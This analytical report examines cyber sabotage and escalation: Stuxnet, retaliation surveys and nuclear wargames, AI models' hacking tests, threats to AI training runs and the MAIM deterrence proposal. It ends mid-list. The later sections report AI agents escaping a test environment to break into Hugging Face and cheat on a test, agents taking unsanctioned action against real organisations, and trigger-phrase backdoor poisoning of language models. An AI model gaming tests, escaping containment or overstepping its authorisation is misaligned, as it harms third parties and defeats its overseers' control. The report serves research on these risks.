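Israel bombed Natanz 15 years after Stuxnet became public, but sabotage probably explains little of that delay. Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister from 2007 to 2013, gave other reasons in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that he and Netanyahu had wanted to attack Iran in 2010, 2011 and 2012, but the army chief said in 2010 that the forces were not ready, two senior ministers had doubts in 2011, and the timing clashed with a joint exercise with the United States in 2012. He did not attribute any of these delays to malware. Sabotage may still have helped the doubters argue for waiting, so it could have delayed an attack by a year or two in that period. It can hardly explain the following decade, when the 2015 agreement first restricted enrichment and Israel had to take into account thousands of rockets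 in Lebanon.

The case that sabotage contributed to the war rests mainly on the 2021 attack on Natanz. The attack led Iran to enrich uranium to 60 percent, its stock of that material grew, and Israel then cited Iran's highly enriched uranium to justify bombing. There is decent evidence for each step, but the attackers apparently used explosives, and Iran might have raised its enrichment level anyway after the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018. Hackers also contributed more directly. They weakened air defences and located Khamenei, which made the attacks of 2025 and 2026 less risky, and leaders are more likely to order an attack when they expect few losses. Nobody has shown that either government would have held back without this help.

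The sabotage may have had little effect on the decision to go to war. The collapse of the nuclear agreement, the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the missile exchanges between Israel and Iran in 2024 would probably all have happened without Stuxnet. By the end of 2024, Israel had also badly damaged Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, making an attack on Iran much easier.

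This last reading seems the most convincing for cyber sabotage. The 2021 explosion, a different kind of act, probably pushed the two sides somewhat closer to war. But there is only one such sequence to study, so nobody can compare Iran with an otherwise similar country that was never sabotaged.

### Why the record may understate the risk

Governments mostly choose targets that they expect to be able to attack without starting a war. Because of this selection effect, the attacks that took place are a poor guide to how states would have responded to the ones that leaders considered and rejected.

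At least one attack is known to have been rejected or postponed. The New York Times reported in 2016 that the United States had prepared a plan called Nitro Zeus to disable Iran's air defences, communications and parts of its power grid if diplomacy failed and a conflict broke out. The military shelved the plan after the 2015 agreement made it unnecessary. Counts of incidents therefore include the flooding of bank websites but provide no evidence of how Iran would have reacted to an attack on its power grid.

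Suppose leaders consider 100 operations. Eighty are against minor targets, with a 0.1 percent chance each of causing a war, and 20 are against vital ones, with a 30 percent chance each. Being cautious, the leaders approve all 80 minor operations and only one of the vital ones. The chance that the record shows no war at all is then:

0.999⁸⁰ × 0.7 = 0.65, or 65 percent

The most likely result is a record with no escalation, even though each attack on a vital target is extremely dangerous. If later leaders took that record as permission and approved the other 19 attacks, they should expect five or six of them to cause a war.

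The absence of war after past incidents is also weaker evidence when few of them resemble the case in question. If 110 independent incidents with the same risk cause no war, we can be 95 percent confident that the risk per incident is below about 2.7 percent. If only five of them struck something the victim considered vital, the same calculation for those five gives an upper limit of about 45 percent. The true risk could be far lower, but showing that would take evidence beyond the count.

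Leaders seem to be good at judging what their rivals will tolerate, but that is reassuring only while they stay cautious, and Iran has become less so. The retired general Paul Nakasone told Sabin that Iranian hackers had become more willing to use their abilities, and a security executive said that they had "taken the gloves off". Iran is probably less selective because it is already at war and has less to lose. This makes 2026 a somewhat better test of how victims react to reckless attacks, and so far France has kept to diplomacy and law, at least in public. The test is still limited, because a burning refrigerator is far less serious than a hacked reactor or missile base.

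A state's response also depends on its strength. In 2010 Iran had no nuclear weapons, few skilled hackers and good reason to avoid a war with the United States. It also took a long time to understand what was breaking its centrifuges. Its restraint after Stuxnet is therefore weak evidence of how China or Russia would react if they quickly discovered that a rival had sabotaged something they considered essential to their survival.

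## Survey experiments and wargames on retaliation

Leaders have mostly avoided the attacks that seem most likely to start a war, so history offers little evidence of how victims would respond. Researchers can instead describe hypothetical attacks to volunteers and ask what they would do. By randomly giving them different versions of the same crisis, researchers can also isolate the effect of one detail, such as whether the attacker used a missile or malware. Most volunteers respond to cyber attacks with restraint, but they become bolder when they have a way to disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

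### The same damage from a bomb or a computer

In 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans care about an attacker's weapon or only about the harm it does. They surveyed people about cyber, air and nuclear attacks that caused the same casualties or financial losses. A summary on the political science website Good Authority reports that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same consequences, and were reluctant to respond with force even when a cyber attack had killed thousands.

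This restraint is stronger than Borghard and Lonergan's theory predicts. They expect leaders to hold back because cyber attacks rarely injure anyone, but here people held back even after mass deaths.

*Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge scenarios that combine several features at random, and found that Americans supported answering a cyber attack in kind. According to The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), people chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, and they treated billions of dollars of economic damage much like several deaths. The attacker's motive and whether the target was a business, a hospital or the military made less difference.

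### Doubt about who did it, and when

In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) surveyed the public about attacks that varied in type, effects, time to discovery and how certain the government was about the attacker. Late discovery and uncertain attribution reduced support for retaliation, and covertness mattered more than anything else they tested. Physical attacks that were equally covert also drew less support for retaliation. People may therefore tolerate cyber attacks partly because they are often discovered late and hard to attribute.

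Hedgecock and Sukin found high support for retaliation regardless of the scale of the attack. This seems to contradict Leal and Musgrave, but the results may be compatible because Hedgecock and Sukin measured whether people wanted to retaliate, while Leal and Musgrave measured how harshly. People could want some response to almost any attack but reserve the harshest for attacks that kill.

A second experiment supports the finding about certainty. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), the political scientist Ryan Shandler describes a survey of 2,025 people who chose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent sure that China had attacked the United States in one scenario and 40 percent sure that Britain had in the other. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell. This is mildly reassuring for the first days of a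 crisis, when attribution is weakest. But real officials rarely get a single agreed percentage, and they may feel surer than the evidence allows.

Deniable sabotage may have a different effect. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia that had caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians, then chose a response. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor.

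After a cyber attack, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated, compared with 5 percent after an armed attack. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but milder. Part of the difference between the two rates comes from their definition of escalation, which covers answering a cyber attack with armed force or answering an insurgent attack by targeting the insurgents' sponsor. Under that definition, a cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army could not escalate.

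Sukin and Hedgecock compare the cadets' answers with random choices. If the cadets had answered at random, 43 percent would have escalated after a cyber attack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, and 54 percent actually did. After an armed attack by the same group, 29 percent would have escalated at random, and 9 percent did. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than in the headline numbers.

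The evidence for milder responses is clearer. When the Iranian army had attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran. Only 7 percent did when the attackers were Iranian-sponsored insurgents, although 71 percent of that group thought the ties to Iran were strong. But about a third of cadets answered a cyber attack with armed force, so future officers do not consistently rule out armed retaliation for hacking.

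### Green against Purple

Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports a survey experiment on whether cyber operations make a crisis more dangerous. In December 2018 and January 2019, the polling firm YouGov presented 2,993 people in the United States, Russia and Israel with the same territorial dispute between two imaginary nuclear powers, Green and Purple, and asked what Green should do. For a random half of respondents, the crisis began with a cyber incident. Independently of this, half could choose cyber responses as well as non-cyber ones.

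| Country | De-escalate | Respond in proportion | Escalate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries, and a cyber incident at the start did not make it noticeably more common. Jensen and Valeriano go further and call cyber operations an "offramp", a way for states to respond without force. Their best evidence is that Russians with cyber options chose de-escalation more often than the three-country average would predict, but Russians were more inclined to de-escalate anyway. Among Russians alone, 53.4 percent de-escalated with cyber options and 48.6 percent without. With 500 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

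The figures for shows of military force give more support to the offramp argument. Across the three countries, 243 people chose one when they had no cyber options and 158 when they did. Some of this drop occurred because people had more options to choose from. The number choosing private diplomatic warnings also fell, from 439 to 374, but that is a drop of 15 percent, compared with 35 percent for shows of force. Cyber options therefore probably replaced some military threats, as well as some sanctions, which fell by about as much.

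Among the Russians who wanted to escalate and had cyber options, the most popular choice was an attack on the other side's nuclear command system, which 24 of about 77 chose. This preference is alarming, although Jensen and Valeriano warn that it was not statistically significant. Only eight Americans chose the same attack, significantly fewer than expected.

Earlier games had results similar to those of the YouGov survey. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes crisis games in which players representing China preferred to gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically before doing anything aggressive online. In a follow-up survey of 800 paid online volunteers, 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 percent went on the offensive.

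American officials have shown similar caution. Schneider studied official wargames held between 2011 and 2016 and found that players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. They also showed restraint when the other side hacked them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* suggests two possible reasons for this restraint. The United States may be strong enough to absorb such attacks, or an invisible, unfamiliar threat may not provoke the gut reaction that a physical one does. Only the second reason would apply to weaker countries.

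### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

Unlike these studies, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, gave players a working weapon against an enemy's nuclear forces. They ran the game with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020, at places including Stanford, the US Naval War College, Norway and Argentina. Most players were Americans, and over half had at least 15 years of professional experience. About one in six had nuclear expertise.

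Each team acted as the cabinet of a country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear-armed neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and declares the region its own. In the second, it invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Each team discussed the crisis, picked actions from a list of 16 and wrote a plan. Playing both scenarios took about three hours.

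The organisers randomly varied whether teams had an "exploit" and whether they had a "vulnerability". An exploit was a way into the neighbour's nuclear command system that would stop the neighbour launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams with a vulnerability learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own system. The two were described in almost identical wording. The attack would very probably work and would be fairly hard to trace, and nobody knew how long the access would last.

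| What the team had | Raised nuclear alert, first scenario | Hacked nuclear command, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups combined | 0% |

In the first scenario, 45 percent of the teams that had only the exploit used it. Among teams that also had a vulnerability, the rate was about half that, and some players said they had held back for fear of the same attack on their own side. That fear no longer restrained them after the neighbour invaded, and more than four in five teams in both groups used the exploit. Many players called the exploit less escalatory than the alternatives because it was covert and the victim might not be able to trace it.

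No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about eight of 97 teams did, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had it would be about 0.4 percent. This is good evidence that the exploit made teams more willing to use nuclear weapons. The difference between teams with and without a vulnerability is much less certain, since it amounts to roughly five teams against three.

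Raising the nuclear alert level is a less dramatic step, but it makes accidents more likely. In the first scenario, about 39 percent of teams with the exploit raised their alert level, compared with 28 percent of teams without it. Chance could easily produce that gap in groups of fewer than 60. In the second scenario, 81 percent of teams raised their alert level, including almost 90 percent of those with the exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to raise it.

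The written plans help explain why an advantage made teams more aggressive. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a "counterforce" campaign, an attempt to disable the enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Twenty of these teams relied on hacking alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned no hacking. The exploit seems to have made air strikes on nuclear forces look less suicidal, because the enemy might be unable to fire back.

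### Finding the weakness in one's own system

Acton and Buchanan both expect leaders to act rashly if they learn during a crisis that a rival has access to their nuclear command. The vulnerability tests this fairly directly, because it puts a government in that position. None of the 23 teams that had only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though with so few teams the true rate could still be as high as 12 percent. On these teams, 60 percent of players in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

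Many teams also tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or by automating it. One team told its commanders to launch nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on the command system. Under that order, a commander who mistook an equipment failure for a cyber attack could start a nuclear war. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes several of these plans but doesn't count them, so it is unclear how common they were or whether a vulnerability made them more frequent. The list of 16 actions included raising the alert level but not delegation, which teams had to think of themselves.

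Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer conclude that overconfidence in hacking is more dangerous than fear of being hacked, but the evidence that players were overconfident is mixed. The organisers had told teams with the exploit that it would very probably work, so their use of it is weak evidence of overconfidence. Better evidence comes from the teams without the exploit, just over 30 percent of which planned to hack the neighbour's nuclear command although their instructions said they had no access to it. However, the list of actions offered every team a cyber attack on nuclear command, which may have prompted some of them.

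The exploit was also deliberately unrealistic. Schneider and her colleagues concede that such a powerful attack is probably impossible unless the target state has a highly centralised command system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* likewise argues that a network's structure determines how likely hackers are to get in and how much they can disrupt. Leaders with a weaker exploit might well be more cautious. The game's results apply to leaders who believe, rightly or wrongly, that they have a nearly perfect weapon.

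### Why the studies disagree

A survey respondent decides alone in a few minutes, while the players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* argued in groups for hours. When Schneider and her colleagues gave the same scenario to survey respondents, 73 percent answered questions about it correctly, compared with 97.5 percent of the players. *Wargames as Data* (2023) adds that survey answers tend to reflect people's ideals more than their actual behaviour. Groups can also restrain their boldest members. One player acting as head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

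The results also depend on who takes part. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, so a survey of the general public would probably have found fewer people willing to answer a cyber attack with armed force. The players who used the exploit included nuclear and cyber specialists as well as students, so expertise doesn't guarantee restraint.

In most of these studies, participants also know who the attacker is. Players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* knew who had invaded them and who had access to their nuclear command, so they could not make the mistake that Acton fears, in which a victim blames its current enemy for a third country's hacking. The studies that left the attacker's identity in doubt found participants less willing to retaliate, but they asked about an isolated attack rather than one during a war.

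Hardly any of these studies let the other side respond, which is their most serious gap. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, nobody played the neighbour, and the second scenario was the same whatever a team had done in the first. This made the teams easy to compare, and many wrote plans that anticipated the neighbour's reactions. But no team saw its exploit fail or had to answer a counterattack. A study of single decisions can't show whether a conflict would escalate or die down after several rounds, which is what Borghard and Lonergan's theory is about.

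### From players to leaders

Wargame players know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, so the share of teams that used nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how often real leaders would. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. If having an exploit made teams bolder in a game, it could plausibly do the same to a real cabinet, even if real cabinets are far more cautious overall. Surveys of the public have a more limited use, since voters don't order strikes. They can show whether the public would demand one, and a leader who wants to avoid a strike is in a stronger position if it wouldn't.

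The experiments support the theories of restraint for ordinary cyber attacks, particularly when the attacker's identity is uncertain. Among the theories of danger, they give the most support to Gartzke and Lindsay, who worry about a state that has secretly disabled its enemy's weapons. They give little support to Acton's fear that a frightened victim will launch early. But the victim in the game only received a report that a rival had access. It did not lose its warning satellites, which might have been far more frightening.

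The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* argues that academic research gives policymakers no basis for confidence that cyber operations calm a crisis or even leave it unchanged. That seems right for a crisis between nuclear powers but too sweeping for lesser disputes, where several independent surveys found little support for escalation.

None of these experiments used an AI project as the target. RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on a crisis over advanced AI, and other groups have simulated whole races to build it. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and companies developing advanced AI. The facilitators observed that races were destabilising, that players often reached international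 agreements which then came under strain, and that the security of AI projects was a recurring concern. Because they didn't compare randomly assigned groups, their observations can't show how much sabotage changes a rival's behaviour. A direct test could borrow the design of *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Some teams would discover that a rival had sabotaged their leading AI project, others would suffer an equally long delay from a technical fault, and a live opponent would respond to their moves.

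## Technical evidence on AI systems as attackers and targets

Until recently, sabotaging a particular plant took rare specialists months of work. AI models can now do part of that work in hours. The companies that build the models could become targets too, but no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state sabotaged an AI training run. Most evidence about that danger therefore comes from accidental faults.

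### Breaking into Zero Energy

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, its hardest network, in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute built the network with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a way in, so the models had to find their own.

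GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network.

Several conditions listed in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make OpenAI's public models refuse such work. Zero Energy had automatic defences but no security staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. But the models had no internet connection, and the network was smaller than most, which left fewer ways in. The test can't show whether the models could stay hidden for months,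 as Stuxnet did.

The institute was struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, also found large gains on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

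OpenAI reports that with its safeguards on, GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping hackers. Instead of trying repeatedly to get past those safeguards, a state could more easily use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, governments and criminals will be able to run a model as capable of hacking as Astra by about the middle of 2027.

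### Simulated and real industrial systems

Zero Energy simulates an office network. The AI Security Institute also has an older simulation for industrial equipment called Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower in April 2026. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the office sections, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial controls.

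The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The simulation had no defenders, the model began with access to the network, and the institute could start a fresh attempt after each failure. In a real plant, a failed attempt can set attackers back, as it did the hackers behind Triton.

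Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that attackers have lacked knowledge of the plants more than access to them. If so, it matters a lot whether AI can supply that knowledge. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a forecast from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, predicted that machine learning would help skilled industrial hackers but not less skilled ones. A break-in at a Mexican water utility in January 2026 suggests that less skilled hackers benefit too.

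Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how an unknown hacker, who was using Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from Mexican government organisations, asked Claude to explore a utility's office network. The hacker had shown no interest in industrial systems, but Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the plant's equipment, judged it a valuable target and read the manufacturer's documentation. It then tried a long list of passwords, none of which worked, and Dragos found no sign that the hacker reached the controls. Dragos concluded that AI had made industrial equipment easier for intruders to notice but had not provided any new way to attack it. The models used were considerably weaker than Astra.

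### How Iranian hackers use AI

In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian hacking group that had used ChatGPT to research industrial equipment and write scripts. Two years later the group seems to have built AI into its own systems. Sabin reports that Recorded Future found signs of software that lets users switch between many AI models, and saw traffic between the group's probable servers and servers hosting Claude. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) adds that Recorded Future counted nearly 3,000 servers running ARTEX, an AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself, twice as many as a month earlier. Anybody can download ARTEX, so the count is a better measure of how fast such tools spread than of what Iran is doing.

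It is unclear whether AI helped in the attacks on French supermarket refrigerators. An Israeli specialist told NPR that AI seemed to be helping Iranian hackers understand refrigeration equipment, but Recorded Future had not established this. The security company Claroty tested how much difference AI could make. Claroty had spent six months researching the same make of equipment by hand, and AI repeated the work in 28 minutes for about $6. Claroty already knew what a good answer looked like, which must have helped. Even if hackers starting from nothing needed a hundred times as long, they would finish within two days.

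Manuals don't show how a particular plant's engineers connected its valves, so this kind of research would help less against a target like Natanz than against hundreds of identical refrigerators. Sean Tufts of Claroty also told Sabin that the rise in industrial hacking has more to do with politics than with AI. A Recorded Future analyst quoted by Cybersecurity Dive said that AI had not made Iran a fundamentally different cyber power but had "compressed the distance between intent and action".

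### Fast16 as an exam

The same skills help defenders. When Kamluk presented fast16 in April 2026, he said five leading models had failed to analyse it by themselves. At best, they took it for a rootkit, a program that hides malware, and analysed it no further. They were far more useful as assistants, cutting three weeks of expert work to eight to ten hours.

In July SentinelLABS turned its investigation of the fast16 malware into an eight-stage test, which Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reproduces. Each model received the malware and standard analysis tools but no internet connection, and had to tie every claim to a particular place in the code. Later stages added the programs that fast16 might have targeted, followed by published research that the model had to check against its own findings.

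GPT-5.6 Sol completed all eight stages of the test in each of its three runs. GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption but never finished the first stage. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, but they kept declaring work finished when it still had visible defects. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) says that two of six model families completed the test. The second may have been represented by a model that was not publicly available, since *OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, reward hacking ethics, benchmarking fast16*, a Three Buddy Problem podcast co-hosted by Guerrero-Saade, calls GPT-5.6 Sol the only public model to finish.

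Sol also made serious mistakes. It found that some of fast16's rules matched PKPM and MOHID as well as LS-DYNA, and suggested that fast16 might be a harmless compatibility tool. It withdrew the idea after checking the matches, which produced a working set of changes in LS-DYNA but only fragments in the other two programs.

Researchers guided every run by setting the goal, deciding when to release new evidence and pointing out important errors. But one expert supervising several such models could examine far more old files than before, so saboteurs who count on nobody having time to read their code now face a greater risk of discovery.

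### More attempts and fewer clues

At $168 an attempt, $10,000 would pay for about 60 attacks. If each had a 2 percent chance of success against a well-defended network, 60 attacks on different companies would produce about one success (60 × 0.02 = 1.2). An attacker who has to stop one particular project gains much less, because the first failed attempt may alert its staff and reduce the chances of the rest. Cheap AI therefore helps indiscriminate attackers most, and a government in a crisis will probably have more intruders to sort through.

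Skilled hackers' wages used to be a large part of the cost of such an operation. AI reduces that part, but not the cost of recruiting someone to carry a USB stick into a plant or of building a replica to practise on. It may also weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off by making reconnaissance faster, but the published tests do not show that it gives hackers better control over what happens afterwards.

Attackers' use of AI removes some of the evidence used to attribute attacks. Rare skill used to suggest a state, as it did with Stuxnet, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, challenge the assumption that technical sophistication shows how much of a threat an attacker poses. Code written by a model also doesn't show the attacker's programming habits, and because a model can run at any hour, the timing of its activity reveals less about the attacker's working hours. In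 the Mexican case, investigators recovered a vast collection of the hacker's materials and Dragos examined more than 350 of them, but the hacker is still unknown.

Hackers who use a commercial AI model leave a new kind of trace, because the company that runs the model may have records of their requests. This is little help against a state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

AI agents can also attack targets without being told to. In July 2026, according to Three Buddy Problem, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on a hacking test. The AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If a military AI agent did the same to a rival's power grid, investigators might correctly trace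 the attack to a government that had never ordered it. This would be accidental escalation, and the rival would find it hard to believe the government's truthful denial.

### What can fail in an AI project

A company trains a large model by running thousands of chips together for weeks or months. The chips process the training data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Software regularly saves the weights as a backup.

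| Part | Obvious failure | Hidden failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power and cooling | The chips stop | The chips run slower than they should |
| Chips | A machine crashes | A machine gets sums wrong |
| Training data | Files are missing | Somebody has planted misleading documents |
| Code | The program stops | The program calculates the wrong thing |
| Stored weights | Backups are gone | Somebody has altered a backup |

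Power and cooling in AI data centres depend on industrial controllers, so the attacks on Polish heat plants and French refrigerators give some idea of what hackers could do there. Staff would notice at once if the chips stopped, and could often restart the equipment by hand. The delay would be much longer if an attack destroyed a large power transformer, because replacements can take months or years to arrive.

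Sabotage that only crashes an AI training run worsens a problem that engineers have already learned to manage. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The system still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

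Silent errors are harder to deal with. In 2021 Meta's engineers described a processor that seemed healthy but calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, which caused files to disappear from a database. Google wrote in 2023 that it expected such errors to affect the training of its Gemini model every week or two, and that it looked for them by repeating calculations and comparing the results. In 2025 Amazon researchers compared faulty machines with healthy ones and found that most individual errors were small, but some training runs produced different weights and a few showed sudden jumps in training error.

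### Hourly backups and a 20-day error

Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run and saves a backup every hour. If hackers cut the power and staff need six hours to restore it, the company loses those six hours plus at most one hour of training since the last backup.

Suppose the hackers instead introduce a slight calculation error into the training code on day 40, and engineers discover it on day 60. Every backup made after the change contains the error. If the company still has a backup from just before the change, it can restore that and repeat 20 days of work.

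| What happens | Time lost | Share of a 90-day run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power cut with six hours of repairs | Up to 7 hours | 0.3% |
| Error hidden for 20 days, old backups kept | 20 days | 22% |
| Error hidden for 20 days, backups deleted after 14 days | 60 days | 67% |

The hackers would need about 69 such power cuts to cause the same delay as the hidden error, which is 20 days (480 hours). At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a run on 100,000 chips would waste up to $1.4 million because of one power cut and $96 million because of the hidden error.

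The second row applies only if engineers can tell when the trouble began. If they can't, they may have to test one backup after another, or go back further than necessary because they no longer trust any of them. The loss may also be less than 20 days, because further training may correct a small error or the company may accept a slightly worse model.

A weekly check on separate machines, running code from a separate source, could limit the loss from the hidden error to about seven days. More frequent backups would hardly help. The machines have to be separate because fast16 spread through whole networks so that every computer would give the same wrong answer.

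Engineers training an AI model have an advantage over Iran's weapons researchers, the probable targets of fast16, because they can test the unfinished model every day, whereas the researchers apparently could not test a bomb. An error big enough to hold a project back will probably show up in falling scores or slower progress, although the team may blame its own design choices, and an error too small to notice may not delay the project much. Hidden sabotage would have to cause errors between these two sizes, and nobody has published a good estimate of how wide that range is.

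### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to teach it something its developers do not want. In 2023 researchers showed that for about $60 they could have tampered with 0.01 percent of some popular image datasets. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make language models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between the smallest model and the largest, which had about 20 times as many parameters and far more training data. A larger dataset therefore protects against poisoning less than most researchers had assumed.

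The largest of those models had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy effect to produce, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could quietly make a leading model worse at research. A model with a hidden trigger also works normally until somebody uses the trigger, so it may not slow its developers down until they discover the trigger and have to decide whether to retrain the model.

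### Security against theft and against sabotage

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) set out five security levels for AI laboratories. A laboratory at the first level can stop amateurs, while one at the fifth can probably stop the most capable states, even when they make the attack a top priority and commit perhaps a thousand people and a billion dollars to it. RAND identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory and expected that reaching the fifth level would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

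These levels concern theft. Many of the measures, such as vetting staff and isolating networks, would also hinder saboteurs, but some would not. Limiting how much data can leave the building makes the weights harder to steal but does not stop anyone from corrupting them. RAND also recommended keeping copies of the weights on only a few closely watched systems, whereas a company worried about sabotage would want more copies in more places, including some offline.

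Criminals and spies already attack AI systems. Microsoft (2026) described intrusions aimed at three kinds of software that connect AI models to company data, and warned that such systems hold many passwords and access rights in one place. However, the targets were businesses that use AI, not companies training a frontier model.

In the closest confirmed case of a sabotaged training run, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It denied online reports that the damage had affected more than 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars. The case shows that an insider can sabotage training, but not how much delay a state could cause. States may also have sabotaged earlier runs without being noticed. Llama 3's training was interrupted 419 times, and three more interruptions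 caused by sabotage would probably have been mistaken for hardware faults.

### Drones over Gulf data centres

States have physically attacked data centres. Amazon said that in March 2026 drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to put out fires caused further damage. The sites provided general cloud services, and the interruptions affected banks and other businesses. There is no public report that the strikes stopped the training of a leading AI model.

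Repairing a bombed building takes far longer than restarting after a power cut, and replacing thousands of advanced chips could take longer still. But if a copy of the model's weights and code survives elsewhere, the company can resume training from the last backup once it finds enough chips.

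## The proposal to deter AI projects by threat of sabotage

If sabotage can delay an AI project, the threat of it might persuade a rival not to race at all. This idea is the core of *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

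Hendrycks and his co-authors predict such a standoff and recommend making it more stable. The prediction looks stronger than the recommendation. A government frightened enough of a rival's AI would probably try to sabotage it, but it is doubtful that the threat of sabotage would make the rival hold back.

### The argument and its ladder of attacks

MAIM depends on five claims:

1. A rival that alone had superintelligence would threaten other states' survival.
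2. Those states can see it coming.
3. They can disable the project in time.
4. The rival believes that they would do so.
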